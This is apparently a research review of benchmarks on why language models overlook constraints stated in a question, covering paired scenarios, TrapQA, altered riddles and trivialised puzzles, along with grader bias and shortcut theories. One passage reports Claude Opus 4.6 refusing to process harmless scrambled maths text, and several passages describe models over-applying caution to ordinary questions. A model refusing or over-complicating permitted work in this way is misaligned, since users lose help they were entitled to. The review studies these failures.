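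These gains are the most that missing information could account for on these questions. GPT-5.4 missed 8.4% of the constraints without any clause and 3.0% when the prompt stated them. Even if missing information caused all the errors that stating the constraint fixed, the remaining 3% would need another explanation. It probably caused fewer, since stating the constraint should also help under the other two explanations.

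The selection of scenarios is more direct evidence against the missing-context explanation. Li and colleagues excluded scenarios if raters disagreed on them or if the constraint was only probable or open to dispute. A model that missed a constraint in the remaining scenarios was therefore usually reading the question differently from nearly everyone who had rated it. Because this screening removed most of the ambiguity, the result can't show how often ambiguity causes errors in unscreened questions.

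The viral car wash question is less clear-cut than these scenarios. In Wunderlich's survey, 28.5% of people chose "walk", whereas CORE-100's raters chose the tempting action in only 3.5% of their answers when the constraint was present. Some of the difference may come from the participants, since trained raters probably read more carefully than people answering inside a mobile app. But the CORE-100 result doesn't prove that the car wash question's original wording is equally clear.

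### Prompting fixes, scored on pairs

Telling a model to check its assumptions may simply make it more cautious. Suppose such a prompt raises pA from 0.80 to 0.90 and pR from 0.20 to 0.35. A test that only used questions with the constraint would show a 10-point gain, even though selectivity (pA − pR) fell from 0.60 to 0.55.

Li and colleagues tested three fixes on Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B. One told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. This third fix, *goal decomposition*, resembles the Task step that Jo credits with the improvement in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

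With twelve planned comparisons, there would be about a 46% chance of at least one p-value below the usual 5% threshold even if no prompt had any effect, assuming the tests were independent. The researchers therefore applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on.

Goal decomposition raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, the only difference that remained significant after correction (p = 0.0032 uncorrected, 0.038 corrected). The gain is small, but R1 had little room to improve on constraint-present questions, where its accuracy rose from 96.4% to 99.7%. Over-application stayed about the same.

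The same prompt lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.056, mostly because the model missed more constraints. This result had the second-smallest p-value but was not significant after the correction. Still, it gives little reason to expect a prompt that helps one model to help another.

For GPT-5.4, all three prompts improved accuracy on constraint-present questions by only 0.4 points, even though about half of its answers to the presence questions were wrong. Stating the constraint helped it much more than asking it to find the constraint. The small gain from the prompts counts against the simplest form of priority ordering, which predicts a large gain when a model has to examine the goal before answering. But the published scores don't show whether GPT-5.4 did the requested analysis carefully or wrote a perfunctory list.

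A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, then check whether its answer would still achieve the goal. The researchers treated this prompt as a reference point and left it out of the twelve planned comparisons. With it, R1's accuracy on constraint-present questions barely changed, but its rate of over-application rose from 12% to 43%, which a test using only constraint-present questions would have missed. R1 may have answered as if the resource or place were really unavailable.

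Jo also never paired the car wash question with an errand that doesn't need the car. If Sonnet 4.5, given the four steps, also recommended driving to buy a gift card next door, most of its gain would come from caution. CORE-100 doesn't settle this either, because Li and colleagues didn't test Jo's steps.

### Why goal decomposition had looked like a fix

The first version of Li and colleagues' paper recommended goal decomposition, which had raised accuracy on HOB by 9.0 points for Llama 4 Scout and 6.3 points for GPT-5.4, with no improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues took the gains to be "consistent with the failure being in processing order", which is the priority-ordering account.

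Extra caution may explain those gains, since cautious answers score well whenever the constraint is present. But it can't fully explain why the result on CORE-100 was different, because GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing there even on the constraint-present questions alone. The newer test also uses different scenarios and makes models choose between fixed options instead of answering freely.

HOB used another language model, Qwen3-32B, to grade free answers. The grader's instructions included the expected answer, the tempting answer and a description of the constraint. To find out how much this information affects the grades, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers that the fixed rule had already scored. GPT-5.4 graded them once with instructions like HOB's and once with neutral instructions.

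With the neutral instructions, GPT-5.4 agreed with the fixed rule on all 480 answers. With the HOB-style instructions, it agreed on all 360 answers to the three versions in which the constraint holds, but on only 25 of the 120 answers to the constraint-absent version. Of those 120 answers, 96 were correct, and the grader marked 95 of them wrong. Its instructions still described the constraint from the other half of the pair, so a grader told that the object is too heavy to carry will reject "carry it" even when the question is about a lamp.

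Grading instructions can also bias scores in less obvious ways. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the text of a grading rubric can help predict a model grader's verdicts before anyone looks at the answers.

The audit exaggerates the problem for HOB, because on constraint-absent questions HOB's grader was told that the constraint had been removed. But the grader was still least reliable on those questions. Two people regraded 300 answers and agreed with it on an average of 89.7% of them. On constraint-absent questions, one agreed with it 86.8% of the time and the other 74.7%.

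In the study that proposed the routing explanation, Li and colleagues reported that prompts of this kind lowered accuracy on constraint-absent questions by about 44 points, but the largest drop in the twelve planned comparisons on CORE-100 was 5 points. This difference may also be due to the use of a model grader. The 44-point figure came from an earlier set of scenarios graded by Qwen3-32B, so it is weak evidence that such prompts make models much more cautious.

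### Claims that changed between versions

The current version no longer describes goal decomposition as a general remedy, and its argument about processing order no longer has the result that supported it. The first version also reported nearly perfect agreement between the grader and people, with a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.95. The newer check found a kappa of 0.79.

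The headline accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. The first version emphasised that no model exceeded 75% when a question counted as correct only if all ten answers were right. DeepSeek R1 scored 64.2% by that rule, although 83.1% of its individual answers were right. The strict rule is useful for measuring reliability, but it makes an inconsistent model look as if it rarely finds the answer.

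The first version's finding that models tend to do worse when the constraint is absent has held up under better conditions. On HOB, 12 of the 14 models did worse without the constraint, and the average drop across all 14 was 18 points. The loose edits and the grader may both have contributed to that drop. CORE-100 has neither problem, yet all ten models still did worse on the constraint-absent versions, with average accuracy falling from 94% to 78%.

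### Over-application under each explanation

None of the three explanations was meant to cover over-application, where a model avoids the usual answer even after the constraint is removed. They all explain why a model follows a salient cue when it shouldn't, whereas a model that chooses movers for a lamp has rejected the answer the cue suggests for no good reason. Priority ordering explains this least well. If a model settles on the salient cue first, or gives it too much weight, removing the constraint should make the usual answer even more likely.

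Adding a general preference for caution to the earlier equation solves the problem:

log-odds of the tempting answer = pull of the cue − pull of the constraint − caution

Suppose the cue adds 4, the constraint subtracts 5 and caution subtracts 6. The total is −7 with the constraint and −2 without it, so the model picks the cautious action both times. If a stronger cue adds 12, the total with the constraint is +1, and the same model misses the constraint. Underweighting the constraint is therefore compatible with both errors, but it explains only the missed constraint. The preference for caution must have another source, perhaps training that rewards safe advice.

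The missing-context account can explain some over-application, because the question appears sincere. People don't normally ask whether they need help with a lamp, so a model may answer as if this lamp were unusually large. The raters did find the constraint-absent versions less natural, scoring them 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 on average across the three rounds, compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the constraint-present versions. But they chose the cautious action for the same odd questions only 10% of the time. A model that chooses it 39% of the time is adding complications that most readers don't.

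Pattern matching fits over-application more easily. A model may have learned that questions about moving household goods usually end with advice to hire movers, and repeat that advice for a lamp. It may also have learned that the careful option is right whenever a question contrasts it with a quick one. Either pattern would produce good scores on a test of trick questions. But neither resembles the association between short distances and walking that is supposed to explain the car wash error. Anyone who explains each error by a different pattern needs to specify in advance which pattern applies to which question.

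Early commitment in its strict form can't easily explain the pairs that models get right. In 41 to 88 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model, the answer changed correctly when the constraint did, so information about the constraint must have affected the answer. That information could still have been an association, since text about couches mentions movers and vans much more often than text about lamps does.

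Models' trouble with presence questions fits this possibility. Heaviness is a familiar property of couches, but whether a car has to come along on a trip depends on the purpose of the trip, so a model is less likely to get the answer from associations with the car alone. A stricter test would change only a stated fact about the object, preferably to something that contradicts what people usually write about such objects.

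## Common associations against a fact stated in the prompt

TrapQA, a benchmark that Hu, Tong and colleagues published in July 2026 and revised in October, sets a stated fact against a common association. One question describes a theoretical physicist, inventor and university teacher who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, the Max Planck Medal and the Franklin Medal. This description fits both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, but a final clause adds that the scientist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", so the answer is Fermi. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 Instant both chose Einstein, according to the project page, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate Testing Reasoning Against Priors*.

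The clause that rules Einstein out also names the theory he is best known for. If the model answers from associations between words, "special relativity" could make it more likely to answer "Einstein", even though the sentence rules out the connection.

### Pairs of scientists

The Einstein question comes from Scientist QA, the larger of TrapQA's two parts, with 2,925 questions. Hu and colleagues took scientists' profiles from Wikipedia, removed the names and searched for pairs with very similar careers. Gemini then wrote a biography that fits both scientists, along with a constraint that rules out exactly one of them. GPT helped filter out invalid questions.

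In the names-only setting, the prompt contains the biography, the constraint and the two names, and the model cannot search the web. It has to rely on its training to work out which scientist the constraint rules out. In a second setting, the prompt also includes both scientists' profiles, which contain this information.

Each question comes with two *probes*, separate questions about the fact the constraint depends on. For example, if the biography describes someone who never won the Nobel Prize in Physics and the candidates are Einstein and Edward Witten, one probe is about whether Einstein won it and the other is about whether Witten did.

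| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Names-only errors when both probes are correct | Share of names-only errors with both probes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45% |
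| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 2.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 6.2% | 53% |

Across the eight settings, the models made 3,088 errors with names only. For 1,718 of these errors (56%), the same model answered both probes correctly. The last column can be misleading on its own. Gemini's figure there is 80%, but Gemini almost always passes the probes and rarely gets the main question wrong.

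Missing knowledge still matters. In every setting, a model's error rate on the main question was higher when it failed at least one probe (between 19% and 41%) than when it answered both correctly.

### Whether the models really knew the facts

Lucky guesses on the probes explain few of the 1,718 errors, though a single yes-or-no question is easy to guess right. The right answer is "yes" to one probe and "no" to the other, so a model that knew nothing and guessed each answer independently would get both wrong as often as both right, even if it tended to say "yes". The models got both probes wrong in only 76 of their errors.

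Unreliable memory is harder to rule out. A model that recalled each fact correctly 80% of the time would get both probes right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%. It could pass the probes and then get the same fact wrong in the main question, without any association overriding it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model never stored from facts it stored but fails to retrieve. Thinking let models optimised for it recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to give directly.

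That offers a second explanation for why thinking helps in Scientist QA. High thinking cut Claude's error rate by about three quarters, and DeepSeek's reasoning model made far fewer errors than its chat model. On the priority-ordering account, thinking lets the model apply the constraint before it answers. But thinking may also just help the model recall who won which prize. The system prompt on the project page forbids reasoning steps in the reply, so a model with little thinking has almost no chance to do either in writing.

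The models' own confidence scores are partly consistent with unreliable memory. In seven of the eight settings, average confidence was 6 to 21 points lower for wrong answers than for right ones. DeepSeek Chat was the exception, averaging about 85 out of 100 for both. Asking each probe and each main question many times would help separate the explanations. If a model passed the probes every time and still chose Einstein in most runs, poor recall would be an unlikely cause.

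### Fame does not predict the errors

Hu and colleagues found that every model setting had a lower error rate when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist, although the Einstein example suggests that models tend to pick the more famous name. They scored fame by the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3% of the questions. Claude's error rate with low thinking was 17.4% on those questions and 34.2% on the rest.

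Fame could make a model more likely to choose a scientist, or less likely, because the model has learned more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. Even when a model passed only one probe, so that its probe answers didn't settle the question, it chose the more famous scientist no more than half the time. A general tendency to choose famous names therefore explains little.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be more specific, linking a person to a particular prize, university or role. This is possible, but they did not measure that pattern, and it replaces one they could measure. If they are right, Einstein and Fermi are also an unrepresentative example.

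All eight settings missed ten of the questions, which is some evidence of a shared cause, because independent errors would almost never coincide that often. Five of the ten concern education and three concern awards. Shared associations could explain the errors, as Hu and colleagues suggest, but so could mistakes in the answer key, because the questions come from profiles and a profile may omit a university that the scientist attended.

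The errors also occur on subjects other than scientists. In an extension with 500 questions each on athletes, musicians and buildings, GPT-5.2 got 7%, 10% and 17% wrong.

### Everyday choices

The second part of TrapQA, Real-Life Constrained QA, has 500 questions with two options each. In one question, a driver's rideshare account is locked, and a partner garage can unlock it only after photographing the plate and sticker on the car. The garage's office is a short walk from the driver's apartment. The options are to walk to the office or drive the car there.

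This is close to the car wash question, but the prompt states what has to happen to the car. Other questions also make the vehicle's location clear through the options. For example, one offers a choice between driving a shuttle bus to an inspection pad and walking there "without the bus", so the bus can't already be at the pad.

Hu and colleagues began with Small World of Words, a database of the first words that come to people's minds when they read a cue word. They cleaned these associations and sorted them into eight templates, such as tasks that need a vehicle or a physical document. They used GPT to turn the templates into scenarios and Claude to check the scenarios for ambiguity and plausibility. They then removed weak questions by hand, including those that had two defensible answers, had an implausible shortcut or needed specialist knowledge.

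They also removed questions whose constraint was "too explicit", so the error rates are for facts that usually require a further inference, not for constraints spelled out in full. In one question, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the reader has to infer that the tractor must be at the ramp.

| Model | Errors out of 500 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18 | 3.6% |
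| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-chat (V3.2) | 182 | 36.4% |

Of the 78 questions in which someone has to check an identifying number on a vehicle, 44 were missed by at least one model, compared with 10 of the 42 questions about positioning, handing over or loading a vehicle. The constraint may be easier for models to apply when the errand itself involves moving the vehicle. But DeepSeek made more than half of all the errors, so the comparison largely reflects one model.

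These questions have no probes, so the results don't show whether the models knew the facts they failed to use. The models seem unlikely to lack knowledge about something as ordinary as photographing a car, and other researchers have checked for such gaps by asking models again about the common sense they ignored.

Hu and colleagues refer readers to Appendix G for an experiment on the car wash question, but the appendix describes how they built the everyday questions and gives no car wash result. The car wash question therefore illustrates their theory, while the evidence for the theory comes from other questions.

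### The key-task model

Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error with a *latent key-task model*. "Latent" means that its parts are hypothetical and nobody observes them directly. It works in four steps:

1. The prompt, z, activates several cues, which the model calls keys (k). In the car wash question, these include "50 metres" and "car wash".
2. Each key is linked to tasks (t), according to how often they went together in training. "50 metres" might lead to choosing how a person covers a short distance, and "car wash" to getting a car cleaned.
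3. A key and a task form a path, and each path favours an answer (y). The first path leads to "walk" and the second to "drive".
4. The probability of an answer is its average over all the paths, weighted by how active each path is.

In symbols, the last step is:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z, k, t)

The sum runs over every combination of key and task. In training, π(k) is how common key k is, and π(t | k) is how often task t goes with that key.

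The main theorem compares a shortcut path, marked s, with the right path, marked r:

P(yₛ | z) / P(yᵣ | z) ≳ [π(kₛ) / π(kᵣ)] × [π(tₛ | kₛ) / π(tᵣ | kᵣ)] × [P(yₛ | z, kₛ, tₛ) / P(yᵣ | z, kᵣ, tᵣ)] ≥ 1

The odds of the shortcut answer are at least roughly the product of three ratios: how much more common the shortcut's key was in training, how much more often that key went with its task, and how much more reliably the shortcut path produces its answer. The first two ratios are at least 1 by the definition of a shortcut, and the third is at least 1 by assumption, so the shortcut answer is at least as probable as the right one.

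Suppose "50 metres" is five times as common as "car wash", its link to its task is twice as strong, and both paths produce their answers equally reliably. The odds are then 5 × 2 × 1, or 10 to 1 in favour of "walk". These invented numbers give log-odds of +2.3. Li and colleagues measured values of this kind in open-weight models.

A second theorem gives a minimum for the resulting error. If the model prefers the wrong answer by 40 percentage points and an ideal reasoner would be certain of the right one, the two sets of probabilities differ by at least (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This minimum shows how wrong the model must be once it prefers the shortcut, but it isn't evidence about why the model prefers it.

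### What the theorem assumes

By Bayes' rule, the balance between the two keys depends on the prompt as well as on training:

P(kₛ | z) / P(kᵣ | z) = [P(z | kₛ) / P(z | kᵣ)] × [π(kₛ) / π(kᵣ)]

The first ratio on the right-hand side represents how the details of the prompt could favour one key over the other. Under Assumption 3.1, only two keys matter and the prompt doesn't change their relative weight, so this ratio is 1. Assumption 3.2 applies the same conditions to the tasks.

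Under these assumptions, training frequency is the only factor that can determine the outcome. The theorem therefore shows what follows if a stated fact can't outweigh a frequent association, but it doesn't show whether this is true of real models, which is the question in dispute.

TrapQA's own results suggest that prompts change the balance. Adding the profiles cut DeepSeek Chat's error rate from 37.2% to 3.4% without changing the training frequencies. In Li and colleagues' paired scenarios, stating the constraint made several models more accurate, while adding an irrelevant clause of the same length did not. A defender of the theory could reply that the added text activates new keys, but would then need a rule for which keys a prompt activates. Without that rule, the theory could fit any result.

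The proof also has a gap. It drops a factor because it is bounded and doesn't depend on the prompt, but that factor can be well below 1. Suppose the shortcut key goes with the shortcut task 60% of the time and with the right task 30% of the time, while the other key goes with the right task 10% of the time and never with the shortcut task. The theorem uses 60/10, a ratio of 6 in favour of the shortcut. But the assumptions rule out all other tasks, so the shares become 60/90 and 10/10, and the ratio is 0.67. If both keys are equally common and both paths equally reliable, the right answer is more likely.

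An extension in the appendix weakens this assumption by letting the prompt multiply or divide each path's weight by up to a factor B. The shortcut paths are then guaranteed to outweigh the right ones only if their combined training frequency is more than B² times as high. For example, if a prompt can change a path's weight threefold, the shortcut paths must be more than nine times as frequent. This result is more useful because it specifies how large the imbalance has to be, but applying it to a particular question requires measuring both B and the training frequencies.

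### Frequency inferred and frequency measured

Hu and colleagues inferred these frequencies from the errors rather than measuring them. For the everyday questions, they used people's word associations as a guide to likely shortcuts. Those associations may resemble the ones a model learns, but they don't measure how often "short walk" appears near "walk" in its training text.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) controlled the frequencies directly in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They trained models from scratch on artificial statements that shared most of their words but differed in a short distinguishing part, and made one type of statement 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The rate at which the models gave the common type's answer for the rarer type rose in proportion to the logarithm of this ratio. Errors also rose as the distinguishing part became shorter relative to the shared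 text.

That is good evidence that imbalance alone can cause this kind of error. A short constraint at the end of a long biography is similar. But the artificial statements were random sequences that the models had to memorise, so there was no general rule they could have learned to get the right answer.

When such a rule exists, frequency matters less as training continues. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but France appears about three times as often in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data. Early in training, the best predictor of a model's answers was how often each name had appeared. Later it was the name's position in the question, and finally the countries' sizes.

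The researchers also trained small models on text in which countries appeared about equally often, and these models relied much less on frequency early in training. This is experimental evidence that uneven frequency in the training text causes the reliance, although choosing different text may have changed other things too. In the largest OLMo-2 model, with 32 billion parameters, actual size began to guide the answers after about 400 billion words and word pieces of training. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never reached that stage.

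France still appeared more often when the largest model learned to compare areas. A frequent association can therefore cause errors at one stage and mostly lose its influence later. The two studies disagree about the effect of model size, since Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models. The tasks may explain the difference, because greater capacity helps a model learn a rule only if the training data contains one.

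### Consequences for the explanations

Missing context doesn't explain the errors on the everyday questions well, because the prompt often states both what has to happen and that the vehicle would otherwise stay behind. When a model tells the rideshare driver to walk, the error can't come from an unstated detail about where the car is. Some of the 500 questions may still be ambiguous, but ambiguity would have to be common to explain Claude's 81 errors when Gemini made only 18.

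Scientist QA leaves even less room for a different reading, since the model has to pick one of two named people. Errors nearly disappear when the prompt includes the profiles, which supply the fact that the constraint depends on. Including them is similar to stating the constraint in the car wash question. It should help under every account, so the drop in errors doesn't specifically support missing context.

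The best models' low error rates are evidence against a strong pattern-matching account, in which the usual association always determines the answer. Hu and colleagues designed every question to have a tempting shortcut, and Gemini still answered about 97% correctly in both parts. Gemini wrote the scientist questions, which might have given it an advantage, but it also did best on the everyday questions, which GPT wrote.

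As with BrainBench, a habit of choosing the less convenient option could inflate the everyday scores, because bringing the vehicle is the right answer in all the published examples about vehicles. A similar habit would help less on Scientist QA, where always choosing the less famous scientist would give about 61% correct, far below Gemini's score.

Even the weaker models don't fit the strong account well. With two options, guessing gives an error rate of 50%, and an association that always determined the answer would push it towards 100%. No model's error rate exceeded 38% on either part of TrapQA. By contrast, 33 of the 53 models in Wunderlich's car wash test were wrong in all ten runs. The car wash question seems to have an unusually strong shortcut or an unusually weak constraint. A wording that models have seen many times, such as a famous riddle with one fact changed, might have a similarly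 strong effect even when the prompt states the constraint explicitly.

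## Well-known puzzles and maths problems with one fact changed

Some of the clearest evidence that models lean towards usual text comes from simple tasks rather than puzzles. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested five models on 11 such tasks, including decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same for both.

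"Autoregression" is next-word prediction, which makes up most of a model's training. McCoy and colleagues predicted that this training would make models worse at producing unlikely answers, doing rare tasks and, to a lesser degree, handling unlikely inputs. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. It correctly translated English into the most common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, 42% of the time, and into a rare form 23% of the time. The researchers claim only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that models can't do them.

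They based the predictions on a Bayesian analysis. Suppose that a is the correct decoding of a coded message x, and b is a more common sentence that differs from it by a word:

P(a | x) / P(b | x) = [P(x | a) / P(x | b)] × [P(a) / P(b)]

The first ratio on the right measures how much better a fits the coded message, and the second compares how common the two sentences are. For a perfect decoder, b doesn't fit at all, so its frequency is irrelevant. But suppose a model decodes imperfectly and the message favours a by only 50 to 1. If b is 200 times as common as a, the model prefers b by 4 to 1. In natural logarithms, that is 5.3 − 3.9 = +1.4. The same subtraction describes underweighting, with the common sentence as the cue and the coded message as the constraint.

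Reasoning models do better on these tests but show the same trend. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of them on OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, a gap of 45 points compared with 38 points for GPT-4. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

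Task rarity had a much weaker effect. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately (99.9%) as from the first letters (100%), though it used far more reasoning. Accuracy differed only when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking for words that all began with "i" to be sorted in reverse alphabetical order.

The closest test on 2026 models is *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026). It took problems from the AIME, a US school maths competition, and scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the letters in a zigzag. For most of these, the prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. Average accuracy fell by 3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47 and 53 for two smaller open-weight models. It fell by 52 for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because the model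 refused to process the scrambled text.

These results show that the best models can handle very unusual input. They don't show whether unlikely answers are still harder for them, because the answers stayed the same. They are also weak evidence about memorisation, since a model that has unscrambled a published problem can still recall its solution.

### Three meanings of pattern matching

Altered puzzles help separate three things that people call pattern matching. In a well-known riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on the boy says, "He's my son." The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. An altered version leaves out the death and states openly that the surgeon is the boy's father. A model that still answers "mother" could be doing any of the following:

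- *Exact recall*: it reproduces the stored answer to a text it has seen.
- *Template following*: it recognises a type of problem, here a riddle about a hidden assumption, and applies the method that usually solves that type. Given a river crossing with nothing to keep apart, it would still plan several trips.
- *Favouring likely output*: it gives extra weight to an answer because the words are common, whether or not it has seen the problem.

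Each predicts a different pattern of errors:

| Change | Exact recall | Template following | Favouring likely output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers, same method | More errors | Little change | Little change, unless the new answer is less usual |
| One fact changed, so the old method fails | More errors | More errors | More errors if the old answer is more usual |
| The altered problem in new wording | Errors mostly disappear | Errors remain if the model still recognises the type | Errors remain if the old answer is still more usual |
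| Same task, less usual answer | Little change | Little change | More errors |

The cipher results are good evidence that models favour likely output. Likely and unlikely messages need the same decoding method, and a likely sentence isn't necessarily one the model has seen. Missing context doesn't explain the errors, because each message has only one correct decoding.

### Riddles with the trick removed

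For *The Riddle Riddle*, researchers at Princeton collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is just three days after Friday.

Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times with thinking off. They got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the genuine ones (50.5%).

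Every model did worse on the altered riddles, with Gemini 3.1 Pro showing the smallest drop and Opus 4.6 one of the largest. In 90.8% of the errors, the model had invented a trick, which resembles over-applying a constraint. In Li and colleagues' paired scenarios, Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint but over-applied one in 19 cases, so a model that is good at finding tricks may also find them too readily.

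The comparison with people is not entirely fair. The researchers left out answers from people who already knew the riddle, whereas the models had probably read most of the riddles before. Each person also answered three questions of each kind, so they could have learned from the plain ones that not every question had a trick, while the models saw only one question at a time.

People who read the same words as the models usually gave the plain answer. This weakens another possible argument for the missing-context account, that "How is that possible?" implies the user wants a clever explanation.

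To check for exact recall, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models that reproduced more also solved more of the original riddles (a correlation of 0.88), although stronger models may be better at both.

The comparison between riddles is more informative. When a model had memorised a riddle better, it was more likely to solve the original (an odds ratio of 1.43) and less likely to solve the altered version (0.76), which is what we would expect if models were recalling the exact riddle. But this effect seems too small to explain the whole 34-point gap between original and altered riddles, since an odds ratio of 0.76 would lower a success rate of 50% to about 43%. Much of the rest could come from template following, where the form of a riddle is enough to make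 the model look for a trick.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) separates recall of the wording from other causes by adding a third version of each puzzle. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? The answer is no, and proving it takes some mathematics.

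The researchers' trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can then pair off and all turn maroon, so the answer is yes. The third version keeps this logic but replaces the chameleons with football fans who change teams.

On the full set of 97 puzzles, accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 62.9% on the trivial versions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 87.6% to 74.2% for OpenAI's o3. Older models did much worse, with Gemini 1.5 Pro falling from 79.4% to 17.5%. The researchers wrote reworded versions for 64 puzzles with short answers:

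| Model | Original | Trivial | Trivial and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Rewording the problems helped all nine models in this comparison, by about 11 points on average. This supports exact recall as one cause, because only the familiar wording changed and the logic stayed the same. If exact recall were the only cause, scores on the reworded problems should be close to 100%, since the researchers intended the answers to be obvious, but o1 still got 41% wrong.

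On the full set, o1 gave 39 wrong answers to the trivial versions. Human annotators found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 32 of them, and 22 followed the old solution almost exactly. If old solutions cause most errors but rewording prevents only some of them, the models may still recognise the reworded puzzles, which would be template following. The comparison between the two wordings is imperfect because o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the reworded versions, and a redraft can make a puzzle clearer or more confusing.

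A model can also reach a correct answer using the method for the original problem. o1 correctly answered "yes" to the trivial chameleon puzzle, but it did so by working through the original puzzle's proof and finding that it no longer ruled the outcome out. It did not use the fact that two equal groups could simply pair off. A score based only on final answers would count this as a success.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a similar test based on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with no car behind it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three. The right answer changes if the host behaves differently. If he offers a switch only when the contestant has picked the car, switching always loses.

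In the study's altered version of the Monty Hall problem, the right answer was not to switch, but several models still recommended switching. Stronger models sometimes named the original problem even when the researchers had disguised it, so new wording doesn't always prevent recognition. The Monty Hall error by itself fits all three kinds of pattern matching, because "switch" is the stored answer, the result of the usual calculation and the more common advice.

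*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) is a larger collection with the same difficulty. It contains 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, and 11 models that were nearly perfect on the originals did much worse on the variants. The paper describes the changes in two ways, as preserving the reasoning and changing only the answer, and as making the puzzle as trivial as possible. A model following the template should still succeed after the first kind of change, but after the second the template may produce a wrong answer. Without separate scores for the two kinds, we can't tell which kind of pattern matching caused the drop.

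### When the model treats the changed fact as a mistake

A model may also notice the changed fact but assume it is a typing error. In this form of the missing-context account, the model answers the question it thinks the user meant. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 158 pairs of short problems in Chinese. In one original, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

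The researchers accepted an altered problem only if solving it took a completely different method from the original. They excluded problems where only the numbers had changed, because models already handle those well. They then repeated the test, telling the model in the prompt that the problems were correct and that it should take them literally.

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with the prompt |
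|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.0% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |

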